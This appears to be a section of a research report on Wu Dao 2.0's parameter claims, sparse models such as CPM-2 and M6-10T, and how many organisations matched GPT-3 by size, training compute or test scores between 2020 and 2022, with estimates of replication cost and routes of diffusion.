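The press reports are weakest on whether Wu Dao 2.0 is one model or several. They described a single system that could write essays, paint and predict the shapes of proteins, but Ding and Xiao describe a series of models with different jobs. It isn't clear which of these models the headline parameter count belongs to. Tsinghua University links it to Wen Hui, but puzzlingly says that Wen Hui was "partly trained on" a model of that size. Switch Transformer is also a family of models, but its paper reports each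 one separately.

### The parts with papers behind them

Ding and Xiao name four models as parts of the Wu Dao 2.0 release. The sizes and compute estimates below are theirs.

| Model | Task | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPM-2 (Wen Yuan 2.0) | Chinese and English text | 11 billion dense, 198 billion sparse | not given |
| BriVL 2.0 (Wen Lan 2.0) | relating images to text | 5.3 billion | 9.0 × 10^21 |
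| CogView | generating images from text | 4 billion | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| M6 (with Alibaba) | text and images | 100 billion, sparse | not given |

These models, including both versions of CPM-2, have about 320 billion parameters in total, less than a fifth of 1.75 trillion. The headline figure must therefore refer to something else, for which there is no paper. The two compute estimates are each less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. They are rough, and the list they come from contains at least one clear mistake. It gives 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP for ERNIE 3.0, a Baidu model with 10 billion parameters and 375 billion training tokens, but the 6 × N × D rule gives about 2.3 × 10^22.

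CPM-2 has the most informative paper. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2021) drew on 2.3 terabytes of Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English. They trained the 11-billion-parameter version on Chinese first and then on both languages. To make the sparse version, they copied the finished model several times and used the copies as experts, 32 in each layer. They then trained it further, using a fixed random rule to assign tokens to experts. Each token passes through one expert per layer, so the sparse version should use about 11 billion parameters per token, the same as the dense one. This is one way a laboratory can go from 11 billion parameters to hundreds of billions within months.

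The test scores in the paper are all for the dense version, which has 11 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues compared it with mT5-XXL, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion parameters, on a set of mainly Chinese tests called CUGE. Scores are scaled so that the smallest mT5 gets 100. CPM-2 scored 198 and mT5-XXL scored 190. CPM-2's lead was widest on primary-school arithmetic problems, where it got 69.4% right and mT5-XXL got 61.6%, but mT5-XXL was slightly ahead on reading comprehension. For the 198-billion-parameter version, the researchers measured only how fast it ran on a single GPU, so the paper has no evidence that the extra 187 billion parameters improved the model.

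The CPM-2 team also described PanGu-α, a 200-billion-parameter model from Huawei and partners, as the largest Chinese language model they knew of. They worked at Tsinghua and BAAI, and their paper came out about three weeks after BAAI had announced a model almost nine times that size. Perhaps they wrote the sentence before the launch, or were thinking only of dense models. The omission is weak evidence, but colleagues would probably have mentioned the largest model in the world if it had been available for comparison. They didn't test CPM-2 against PanGu-α either, because Huawei hadn't released the weights.

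The other well-documented piece is FastMoE, the software that BAAI credited for the jump to trillions of parameters. Until then, the only system that could train sparse models at scale depended on Google's own chips and software. *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a free alternative for GPUs and PyTorch, the framework that most researchers already used. The software spreads the experts over many chips and groups the tokens bound for each expert so that the chip can process them together.

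The FastMoE paper's experiments were small. The main one trained a 12-layer language model with 96 experts per layer on eight GPUs for 70 hours and compared it with a dense model that did about the same computation per token. The dense model completed steps about three times as fast because it didn't have to send tokens between GPUs, but the sparse model still reached a lower loss in the same time. In another test, going from two GPUs to eight raised the total speed only two and a half times, from 10 to 25 trillion operations a second. The software also couldn't yet balance the load between experts, which Google's system could do. The paper doesn't report anyone training a trillion-parameter model with FastMoE, though its results don't show that this was impossible.

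In its publicity, Tsinghua University describes FastMoE as 47 times faster than a naive PyTorch implementation. Jiaao He, FastMoE's main developer, explained in an interview with the technology company Zeta Alpha (2021) that this baseline processes tokens one at a time and that nobody would use it to train a large model.

In the same interview, six weeks after the launch, the head of the project, Jie Tang, a professor at Tsinghua and a vice director of BAAI, said that adding parameters to a model through experts does not guarantee better performance. Jiaao He added that the general ability of such models was still unclear. Neither retracted anything BAAI had announced, but readers who had seen both remarks would have been much less impressed by the comparison with GPT-3.

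### Why parameter records were cheap

Alibaba's M6 models show how quickly a developer could raise a model's parameter count. The company first built a dense model with 10 billion parameters, then a sparse version with 100 billion. *M6* (2021) reports a loss of 2.253 for the dense model and 2.297 for the sparse one, so the larger model was slightly worse, though it needed only half the time. On 31 May 2021, the day before BAAI's launch, Alibaba published a sparse model with a trillion parameters. It ran on 480 GPUs, as *M6-T* (2021) reports, whereas earlier models of that size had needed 2,048 of Google's processor cores.

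The company passed ten trillion in October. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, give the dimensions of the model, so a reader can reproduce the headline figure. Each expert consists mainly of two tables of numbers, each 1,024 by 9,984. There are 10,240 experts in a layer and 48 layers:

2 × 1,024 × 9,984 × 10,240 × 48 ≈ 10.05 × 10^12

Nearly all of the ten trillion parameters are in this product. Alibaba could have reached twenty trillion by choosing 20,480 experts per layer, provided that its machines had enough memory to store the model, since memory is what limits the parameter count in a design like this.

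Memory was also the main problem Lin and colleagues worked on. A model of this size doesn't fit on 512 GPUs, so they kept part of it in the host computers' ordinary memory and moved parameters back and forth, which made each training step take about 180 seconds. To save time, they split the training into two stages. In the first, all 48 layers shared a single set of parameters, and a step took 14 seconds. In the second, each layer had its own copy, which was trained separately. The whole run took about ten days and 15,000 steps. By those timings, roughly 11,000 of the steps must have fallen in the first stage, when the model had only about 210 billion distinct parameters, and it had ten trillion only for the remaining 4,000 or so.

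Ding and Xiao put M6-10T's training compute at 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/57 of GPT-3's. They give the same figure for M6-T, which Alibaba trained in a separate run on 480 GPUs of the same type, so it is best read as an approximation. GPU time also indicates a much smaller run, since M6-10T used at most 512 GPUs for ten days, or 14 GPU-years, while Lin and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 would take about 300. The ratio is 1/21 if the GPUs did as much computation per hour in both cases. It is probably lower, because M6-10T's GPUs spent much of their time waiting for parameters to arrive. M6-10T has 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but on either estimate it used less than a twentieth of the training compute.

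With the same number of training samples, M6-10T reached a lower loss than its trillion-parameter predecessor. Lin and colleagues report no task scores for M6-10T, so they leave open whether it was better at actual tasks. They present the work as a demonstration of efficient training, which is a fair description.

Reported parameter counts rose again in April 2022 with BaGuaLu, a system for training sparse models on a new Chinese supercomputer, the New Generation Sunway. Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute co-founded by the provincial government, developed it together. In their table of models, Ding and Xiao list BaGuaLu at 14.5 trillion parameters and add that it is "able to train up to" 174 trillion. Elsewhere in the same report, they write that the researchers trained a 174-trillion-parameter model. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS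 Supercomputer* also reported that Chinese scientists had trained such a model. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), a technical survey, lists 174 trillion as a record in its table of released models and dates it a year too early. The Decoder, a news site, was more careful and wrote of planned models. The wording in Ding and Xiao's table is the safer guide, and it presents 174 trillion as the system's capacity.

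This makes BAAI's June 2021 claim easier to believe but less interesting. Since 480 GPUs were enough for a trillion parameters, a state-backed academy with access to supercomputers could surely have built a model with 1.75 trillion. The model probably existed, but there was no evidence that it was ten times as good as GPT-3 or that it took ten times the investment. Parameter counts don't work as a proxy for the performance of sparse models, although Ding and Xiao suggest using them as a rough proxy for how well Chinese models perform and include BaGuaLu among their examples.

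### What the project left behind

It would be unfair to judge the project only by its headline. BAAI released WuDaoCorpora, the text collection behind CPM-2, when large Chinese collections were scarce. FastMoE let researchers outside Google train sparse models across several machines, and He and colleagues knew of no other PyTorch system that could do this. Zhang and colleagues published the code and weights of CPM-2 and a program that runs a sparse model on a single GPU by loading experts from ordinary memory shortly before the GPU uses them. More than a hundred researchers from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also gained practice in building large models. A government that wanted a domestic industry could reasonably have valued these results more than any benchmark score.

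Wu Dao's clearest successors come from Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, a company that Tang's group set up to develop applications of Wu Dao. Zhipu's models are named after GLM, a training method that the group published in March 2021 as part of Wen Hui. GLM trains a model to fill in blanked-out stretches of text one token at a time, which combines the approaches of earlier models that only filled gaps or only continued a text. Tang told Zeta Alpha that Wu Dao 2.0 was also based on GLM.

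A lecture by Tang (唐) in *GLM* gives dates for the later models: a 10-billion-parameter model in December 2021, GLM-130B in August 2022, the chatbot ChatGLM in March 2023 and GLM-4 in January 2024. The series had reached GLM-5.3 by September 2026. In the lecture slides, Tang concedes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown Chinese research to be a generation behind, a very different tone from the 2021 launch. The group had also changed direction, spending the year after the trillion-parameter announcement on a model less than a tenth as large.

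When Zhipu returned to large sparse models, it published the kind of figures that had been missing for Wu Dao 2.0. A comparison in *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-4.5 with 355 billion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. By January 2026, Zhipu was prominent enough that Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) grouped it with Alibaba, Tencent and Kimi, under its corporate name, Knowledge Atlas.

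Claims that Wu Dao gave rise to the rest of China's AI industry need more care. Zhilin Yang, who later founded Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, is sometimes cited as an example. He co-authored the FastMoE paper, but it lists his employer as Recurrent AI, a private company. He was therefore an outside collaborator, and it would be a stretch to call Moonshot a product of BAAI. The M6 researchers also worked for Alibaba both before and after the launch. Shared authorship is evidence that these groups exchanged knowledge, but not that BAAI trained them.

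A firmer case is Jidong Zhai, a Tsinghua professor who worked on FastMoE and is still working on the same problem. His group's new system, BaGuaLu-2, has trained a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs, compared with eight in FastMoE's main experiment. It sustains over 2 × 10^18 operations a second, fast enough to do the computation used to train GPT-3 in less than two days. FastMoE couldn't yet correct uneven loads. Zhai and colleagues found that better routing has made them rare, but that the load still spikes in about 2.9% of training steps, to as much as 2.6 times the even level. Such a spike can exhaust a chip's memory and halt the whole run, so BaGuaLu-2 adjusts its memory use during training.

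BAAI continued to publish models after 2021, including an Arabic language model and an image generator that accepts several languages. In spring 2022, readers found more than ten plagiarised sections in its 200-page review of large models, which had nearly a hundred authors. BAAI admitted the plagiarism, and Ding and Xiao see it as a sign that the institute struggled to coordinate and check the work of so many people.

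At its conference in June 2026, BAAI presented new models and four agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for users. *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (郑, 2026) describes one agent that searches the literature and helps design experiments, and another that reads heart MRI scans. BAAI developed the heart agent with Anzhen Hospital in Beijing. BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, said that it diagnoses heart disease as accurately as the hospital's best specialists. This claim, too, rests on the developer's word until someone else tests it.

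## Counting the organisations that matched GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

Developers compared many models with GPT-3 between 2020 and the end of 2022, including Wu Dao 2.0. The number of organisations that matched GPT-3 depends on whether the measure is its size, its training compute or its test scores. The table lists the main claims in order of announcement. Where it says "rule", the compute figure is estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the published parameter count and D is the published number of training tokens.

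| Date | Organisation (country) | Model | Total parameters | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Access in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI (US) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | dense | 3.1 × 10^23 | through OpenAI's servers |
| Jan 2021 | Google (US) | Switch Transformer | 1.6 trillion | sparse | 8.2 × 10^22 | open weights |
| Apr 2021 | Huawei and partners (China) | PanGu-α | 207 billion | dense | 6.9 × 10^22 | largest version not released |
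| May 2021 | Naver (South Korea) | HyperCLOVA | 204 billion | dense | unpublished, probably above 10^23 | weights not released |
| June 2021 | BAAI (China) | Wu Dao 2.0 | 1.75 trillion | sparse | unpublished | unclear |
| Aug 2021 | AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | dense | 3.2 × 10^23 (rule) | through AI21's servers |
| Oct 2021 | Alibaba (China) | M6-10T | 10 trillion | sparse | 5.5 × 10^21 | not released |
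| Oct 2021 | Inspur (China) | Yuan 1.0 | 245 billion | dense | 3.5 × 10^23 | through Inspur's servers, on application |
| Oct 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia (US) | MT-NLG | 530 billion | dense | 8.6 × 10^23 (rule) | not released |
| Dec 2021 | DeepMind (UK) | Gopher | 280 billion | dense | 5.8 × 10^23 | not released |
| Dec 2021 | Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab (China) | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 billion | dense | 3.1 × 10^23 | weights not released |
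| Apr 2022 | Google (US) | PaLM | 540 billion | dense | 2.5 × 10^24 (rule) | not released |
| May 2022 | Meta (US) | OPT-175B | 175 billion | dense | at least 1.9 × 10^23 (rule) | weights, on application |
| June 2022 | Yandex (Russia) | YaLM 100B | 100 billion | dense | unpublished, probably above 10^23 | open weights |
| July 2022 | BigScience (multinational) | BLOOM | 176 billion | dense | 3.7 × 10^23 (rule) | open weights |
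| Aug 2022 | Tsinghua University and Zhipu (China) | GLM-130B | 130 billion | dense | 3.1 × 10^23 (rule) | weights, on application |

BigScience was a large research collaboration led by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeepMind has its own row because it was still separate from Google's laboratories at the time. The figure for OPT-175B assumes that Meta made one training pass over its dataset of 180 billion tokens.

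### Counting by parameters

Eleven organisations besides OpenAI announced a model with more than 175 billion parameters. The count excludes Meta, which matched GPT-3's size exactly because it set out to copy the model. It includes BigScience, whose model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters according to the title of its paper. Some lists round this to 175 billion, so a count based on them would miss BigScience.

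Counting only dense models excludes Switch Transformer, Wu Dao 2.0 and M6-10T. Google still qualifies because of PaLM, but BAAI and Alibaba do not, so nine organisations remain.

Developers' claims to have the largest model also depend on such definitions. *Yuan 1.0* (2021) describes Inspur's model as the "current largest singleton language model", where "singleton" distinguishes it from a mixture of experts. Microsoft and Nvidia announced MT-NLG, a dense model more than twice as large, in the same month. Release dates can also be reported inconsistently. The Chinese model PanGu-α came out within a year of GPT-3. Ding and Xiao write that Yuan 1.0 did too, but their own table dates it to October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3.

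### Counting by training compute

Eleven organisations also pass the 10^23 FLOP line, if Naver and Yandex are included as probable cases. Eight of them were in the previous count too. The other three, Meta, Yandex and the Tsinghua–Zhipu group, replace Huawei, BAAI and Alibaba.

Huawei's largest PanGu-α is the clearest example of a model that was larger than GPT-3 but trained far less. Huawei's team stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, less than a seventh of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, a dense model with 207 billion parameters needs about 80 billion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. Ding and Xiao cite the early stop as evidence that a shortage of compute held back some Chinese models.

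Alibaba's M6-10T falls even further below the threshold. BAAI drops out of the count because nobody can estimate the compute for Wu Dao 2.0, but it would stay in if BAAI, Tsinghua and Zhipu were treated as one organisation. Tsinghua researchers worked on Wu Dao, and Ding and Xiao list BAAI as a developer of GLM-130B alongside Tsinghua and Zhipu. Grouping the three leaves both totals at eleven.

Naver's paper describes a version of HyperCLOVA with 82 billion parameters and a Korean-centred collection of 560 billion tokens. Naver also announced a 204-billion-parameter version, which, like Wu Dao 2.0, has no paper of its own. To reach 10^23 FLOP, the larger version would have needed to train on 82 billion tokens, about a seventh of the collection, and the smaller version on about 203 billion. Naver therefore probably passed that threshold with at least one of them.

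The argument for YaLM is similar. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 167 billion tokens, and Yandex had 1.7 terabytes of text, or about ten bytes per token needed. English tokens average about four bytes. Russian tokens are longer because each Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, but an average of ten would be unusually high, so one pass through the text should have been enough.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from the research institute Rethink Priorities, uses a stricter definition, under which a model is "GPT-3-like" if it is dense, learned to predict text and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. The study found nine such models before OPT-175B. The table and the dense models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed give the same number: HyperCLOVA, Jurassic-1, Yuan 1.0, MT-NLG, Gopher, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, LaMDA, Chinchilla and PaLM. Because the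 definition covers only dense models, it excludes Google's GLaM, a sparse model that outperformed GPT-3.

Errors in the compute estimates can also change the count when models are near the line. Epoch AI labels the estimates in its database "confident" if they should be right within a factor of three, "likely" for a factor of ten and "speculative" for thirty. Even with a "confident" estimate of 6.9 × 10^22, a model could be on either side of the line. PanGu-α's exclusion is more certain than that because the number of training tokens is known.

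### Checking published compute figures

Ding and Xiao's survey is the main English-language source on Chinese models of this period. It reports compute in petaFLOP/s-days in the text and in FLOP in a table. Multiplying the petaFLOP/s-days figure by 8.64 × 10^19 should give the FLOP figure.

| Model | Petaflop/s-days in the text | Converted to FLOP | FLOP in the table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
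| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 3,634 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^22 | table 7.5 times too low |
| Yuan 1.0 | 4,095 | 3.54 × 10^23 | 4.10 × 10^23 | table 16% too high |
| PanGu-α | 796 | 6.88 × 10^22 | 5.83 × 10^22 | table 15% too low |
| PLUG (Alibaba) | 427 | 3.69 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^22 | table 2% too low |

The figures for PLUG, a 27-billion-parameter model, agree apart from rounding. For Yuan 1.0, somebody probably treated a petaFLOP/s-day as 10^20 FLOP, since 4,095 × 10^20 rounds to the number in the table. The discrepancy for PanGu-α has no equally obvious explanation. The rule gives a third figure, 5.0 × 10^22, but all three are below 10^23, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the count.

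The discrepancy for ERNIE 3.0 Titan does affect it. At 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, Baidu's model matches GPT-3 almost exactly, while at 4.2 × 10^22 it isn't a GPT-3-class model at all. The difference doesn't look like a slip in converting units. Baidu's researchers estimated that training took 28 days on 2,048 V100s, an Nvidia GPU from 2017. Dividing the table's figure by that amount of GPU time gives a speed per GPU:

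4.2 × 10^22 / (2,048 × 28 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 8.5 × 10^12 operations a second

Assuming nearly the same speed also gives the table's figures for Wen Yuan 1.0 and Wen Hui 1.0, two smaller models trained on V100s. Ding and Xiao therefore seem to have estimated the table's compute figures from GPU time, assuming a low speed. The figure in their text implies a higher speed of 63 trillion operations a second. Both speeds are possible, because a V100 can do up to 125 trillion.

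The figure in the text is much more plausible, because by the rule it implies that Titan was trained on about 200 billion tokens. The other figure, 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, would have been enough to train Titan's 260 billion parameters on only 27 billion tokens, fewer than PanGu-α had been trained on when Huawei stopped. Baidu had trained *ERNIE 3.0* (2021), a predecessor with 10 billion parameters, on 375 billion tokens.

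The table's entry for GLM-130B has a similar problem. It gives 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP and lists 96 A100 GPUs, the generation after the V100, running for two months, but the developers used 96 servers with eight GPUs each. Multiplying the table's figure by eight gives 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the rule gives 3.1 × 10^23 for the 400 billion tokens they reported. Rethink Priorities also places GLM-130B among the models similar to GPT-3.

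Relying on the table alone would remove Baidu and the Tsinghua–Zhipu group from the compute-based count, leaving Inspur as the only Chinese organisation. Two quick checks are worth doing before using any compute figure. The first is to see whether it matches the value converted from the other unit, if the source gives one. The second is to divide the figure by six times the number of active parameters and see whether the implied number of tokens is sensible.

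### Comparing models trained in different languages

OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly on English text. Huawei, Inspur and Baidu trained mostly on Chinese, Naver on Korean, and Yandex largely on Russian. Their training losses aren't directly comparable, because the loss is an average per token, and a token covers a different amount of text in each language and vocabulary. Test scores are a better basis for comparison, but a Chinese reading test has different passages and questions from an English one, so a score of 80% on one isn't equivalent to 80% on the other.

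Ding and Xiao describe two ways to compare Chinese models with Western ones. The first uses parameter count as a rough proxy for capability, which fails for PanGu-α even though the model is dense. The second tests Chinese models on Western benchmarks, using either an English version of the model or translated inputs. The comparison of Baidu's image generator ERNIE-ViLG with OpenAI's DALL-E, for example, used Baidu's translation service. When inputs are translated, the score depends partly on the quality of the translation.

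Ding and Xiao's strongest evidence on language models is that an English version of ERNIE 3.0 set a new record on SuperGLUE. This was a real achievement, but it is weak evidence that Baidu had matched GPT-3. By the rule, Baidu used about a fourteenth of GPT-3's compute for the 10-billion-parameter model. GPT-3 was also notable for not needing fine-tuning, which means further training on each task, and *ERNIE 3.0* itself argues that models trained like GPT-3 do relatively poorly on language-understanding tasks when developers fine-tune them.

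Chinese benchmarks such as CLUE and CUGE made it easier to compare Chinese models, but the results still depend on who ran the tests. Inspur claimed the best results on two parts of CLUE, ZeroCLUE and FewCLUE, and Ding and Xiao's table lists Yuan 1.0 as surpassing ERNIE 3.0. Two months later, *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) compared Baidu's models with Yuan 1.0 on nine tests that provide a few examples of each task. The table below shows the percentage of development questions answered correctly on five of these tests.

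| Test | Yuan 1.0 (245 billion) | ERNIE 3.0 (10 billion) | ERNIE 3.0 Titan (260 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News classification (TNEWS) | 56.7 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Matching abstracts to keywords (CSL) | 83.8 | 79.4 | 86.3 |
| Logical relations between sentences (OCNLI) | 58.1 | 58.1 | 65.0 |
| Resolving pronouns (CLUEWSC) | 82.4 | 84.3 | 90.6 |
| Filling in idioms (CHID) | 76.2 | 80.7 | 84.2 |

Titan beat Yuan 1.0 on all nine tests, by 0.6 to 8.5 points. ERNIE 3.0, with 10 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as Yuan 1.0, matched or beat it on eight. The two companies can't both be right about which model was better, unless they tested in different ways.

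*Yuan 1.0* reports that its scores improved steadily with calibration, which corrects a model's bias towards certain answers, and with label expansion, which lets several words stand for the same answer. Techniques like these can change a ranking without any change to the models, and they may well have done so here.

Baidu's table for tests without examples has a column for GPT-3, but no score for it on the two news-classification tests. The table includes only the versions of PanGu-α with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. OpenAI didn't offer access to GPT-3 in China, which made direct comparisons harder.

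*GLM-130B* (2022) presents a model for both English and Chinese, so researchers can test it against GPT-3 in English and against Titan or Yuan 1.0 in Chinese, without needing a translator or guessing from model size. Success in one language still doesn't guarantee success in the other.

### Counting by tested performance

Requiring evidence that a model performs about as well as GPT-3 leaves six organisations, or seven with BigScience.

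The evidence of matching GPT-3 is strongest for DeepMind, whose Gopher model beat it by about 16 points on MMLU. Google also counts as having matched GPT-3, with GLaM. MT-NLG outscored GPT-3 on all four common-sense tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues give both models' scores, but by less than three points on three of them. AI21 Labs reported that Jurassic-1 was roughly level with GPT-3, but it ran that comparison itself.

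Rethink Priorities assessed the openly shared models from outside the laboratories. It counts a model as a replication of GPT-3 if it has the same architecture and performs within 2% of GPT-3 on the same benchmarks, a standard that Meta's OPT-175B met. It considers GLM-130B probably better than GPT-3 and describes BLOOM only as similar. As of November 2022, it was 90% confident that nobody had yet released a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3 that anyone could download immediately. BLOOM could be downloaded this way, so Rethink Priorities evidently didn't consider it uncontroversially better.

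| Organisation | More than 175 billion parameters | At least 10^23 FLOP | About level with GPT-3 in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepMind | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | yes | yes | yes |
| AI21 Labs | yes | yes | yes, by its own tests |
| Meta | no | yes | yes |
| Tsinghua and Zhipu | no | yes | probably |
| BigScience | yes | yes | borderline |
| Inspur | yes | yes | not shown |
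| Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab | yes | yes | not shown |
| Naver | yes | probably | not shown |
| Yandex | no | probably | not shown |
| Huawei and partners | yes | no | not shown |
| BAAI | yes | unknown | not shown |
| Alibaba | yes | no | not shown |

A model that wasn't shown to match GPT-3 wasn't necessarily worse. Baidu and Inspur used about as much compute as OpenAI, and their models may have been as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English, or better. The third count is the closest to what most people want to know, but it is biased towards developers who worked in English.

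The dates in the first table are also biased, because laboratories often published late. Rethink Priorities dates the completion of Gopher to December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, but DeepMind announced it a year later. A count of published models in mid-2021 would have missed this one, which was already better than GPT-3. Organisations that matched GPT-3 also hadn't necessarily caught up with OpenAI, which had trained the model further by 2022. One of the resulting models, GPT-3.5, powered ChatGPT.

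### Countries and kinds of organisation

The choice of measure changes China's position more than any other country's. Chinese organisations make up five of the eleven in the count by parameters, three of the eleven by compute and one of the six by tested performance. The drop from five to three mostly reflects a real difference, because Huawei and Alibaba built very large models but gave them little training. The drop from three to one is mostly due to the language of the tests. The American count is two by parameters and three by each of the other measures. If the probable cases are right, South Korea, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom each had one developer above 10^23 FLOP, so models of this class had spread to at least six countries within about two years of GPT-3.

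Few kinds of organisation had developed GPT-3-like models by 2022. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, no university, state laboratory, independent group or very small company had publicly developed one on its own. The developers were companies with machine-learning research and more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included such a company. The organisations in the table fit this description, including those with academic or state partners. Tsinghua worked with Zhipu, Peng Cheng Lab with Baidu, and the researchers in BigScience with Hugging Face. EleutherAI, an independent collective, tried to replicate GPT-3, but its largest model, GPT-NeoX, had only 20 billion parameters.

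More people could use such a model than could train one. Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get OPT-175B, subject to Meta's approval. Its summary says in one place that GLM-130B's weights require approval and in another that anyone can download them. Ding and Xiao had to apply for access and state their intended use. The summary also lists BLOOM and GLM-130B as the only models of this kind that were easy to download by September 2022, but it omits YaLM, whose weights Yandex had put online in June under a licence that allows commercial use.

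### How common such models have become

Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counts five AI models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by 2020 and 32 by 2022. By October 2024 there were 127, plus 94 more that probably exceeded that threshold. The data behind a later Epoch AI chart show 453 models by September 2025. These totals include image generators and other systems, but most of the models are language models.

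Counts for past years keep changing as researchers find older models. The later Epoch data include 44 models by the end of 2022, twelve more than the 2024 edition. For 2020, Rahman and colleagues give 11 models in their summary and two in the body of the same report. The trend is much too steep for these differences to obscure it, but they do affect exactly which organisation counts as the third or tenth to match GPT-3.

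Companies still developed most of the models in April 2024, when Rahman and colleagues attributed 71 of 81 to industry alone, six to partnerships between industry and universities, two to universities and two to government institutions. But the companies no longer had to be large. Motif Technologies, a South Korean start-up, released the weights of Motif 3 in August 2026. The model uses 13.2 billion parameters per token and was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, which by the rule takes 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-3.

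## Tracing how developers caught up

A developer may have caught up with a rival by reading its papers, hiring its staff, training on its model's answers or stealing its files. In his Rethink Priorities study of GPT-3's followers, Ben Cottier defined the first four routes in the table and concentrated on the first three.

| Route | How the capability spreads | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
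| Open publication | The developer releases a model, code, data or method | A public paper, download or licence |
| Replication | Another developer trains the same design from scratch and gets nearly the same scores | A stated aim to copy, the same design figures, test results side by side |
| Incremental research | Another developer makes a small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better result | Citations, and borrowed settings or code |
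| Independent discovery | Two developers reach the same result separately | Internal records that predate the rival's publication |
| Movement of staff | Researchers take know-how to a new employer | Employment dates and author lists, followed by a change in the new employer's work |
| Distillation | A developer trains a model on the outputs of another | The provider's account logs, the follower's training data, traces of the original in the new model's answers |
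| Theft | Someone takes weights, code or documents without permission | Access logs, recovered files, court cases |

Several of these can contribute to the same model. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the Gopher team began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 gave the work an organisational push. Staff movement, DeepMind's own ideas and OpenAI's paper might therefore all have contributed to Gopher, and nobody could work out from the publications alone how much each did.

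Theft is the hardest route to rule out. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his study because they didn't seem to have mattered for models like GPT-3. In 2022, Nova DasSarma, an information-security specialist, couldn't think of a stolen model offhand but noted that a victim might have kept the theft quiet.

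### How Cottier measured the delay

Cottier wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", and he added two weaker models that interested him for other reasons. He spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly between April and August 2022, and consulted some 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He gave most of his estimates a 90% confidence interval (in brackets below), a range he judged 90% likely to contain the true value. Many of these ranges span a factor of ten.

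DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The first model as good as GPT-3 to have its weights shared was Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3. It was also the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3. OPT-175B only just met Cottier's 2% limit for a successful replication, on an average over 14 tests. Cottier calls that limit somewhat arbitrary, and with a stricter one his study would have contained no successful replication.

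Both intervals start from the publication of GPT-3, which OpenAI had delayed. Cottier estimates that the paper could have come out four months earlier, which would mean DeepMind needed about eleven months to catch up. DeepMind then held back its own paper on Gopher for about nine months.

### What it cost to repeat GPT-3

Copying GPT-3 was much cheaper than creating it, by Cottier's estimates.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
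|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost of the final run fell by a factor of seven. In both projects, that run accounted for only about a quarter of compute spending, so a developer that announces only the cost of its final run leaves out most of what it spent.

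Better hardware explains much of the drop. Meta used A100 chips, which are up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI used. Cottier also thinks the job had become technically easier because other developers had published methods and software. Meta could have saved more by training a smaller model on more text, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. Cottier estimates this would have cut the compute cost of matching GPT-3 to about a third.

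A developer could also make up for a lack of expertise with money, or for a lack of money with expertise. Cottier thought that with a total compute budget of about $2 million ($0.5–5 million), only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million ($3–30 million), a developer could afford failed attempts and inefficient training, so it would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them.

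### What held followers back and what helped them

Cottier ranks access to compute as the biggest obstacle and expertise as the second. He estimates that compute for an average project cost 16 times as much as salaries (3 to 81 times) and 31 times as much as gathering raw text on the scale of GPT-3's dataset (7 to 97 times). The salary figure leaves out the cost of recruiting skilled people, so it makes expertise look like a smaller obstacle than it was. Cottier acknowledges that a shortage of such people can hold up a project even when their pay is a small part of the budget.

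The ranking doesn't apply to Google or DeepMind, which already had the chips, engineers and data. In Cottier's view, they hadn't yet realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. OpenAI revealed both by publishing. This largely explains why DeepMind needed seven months and the first open copy took 23 months.

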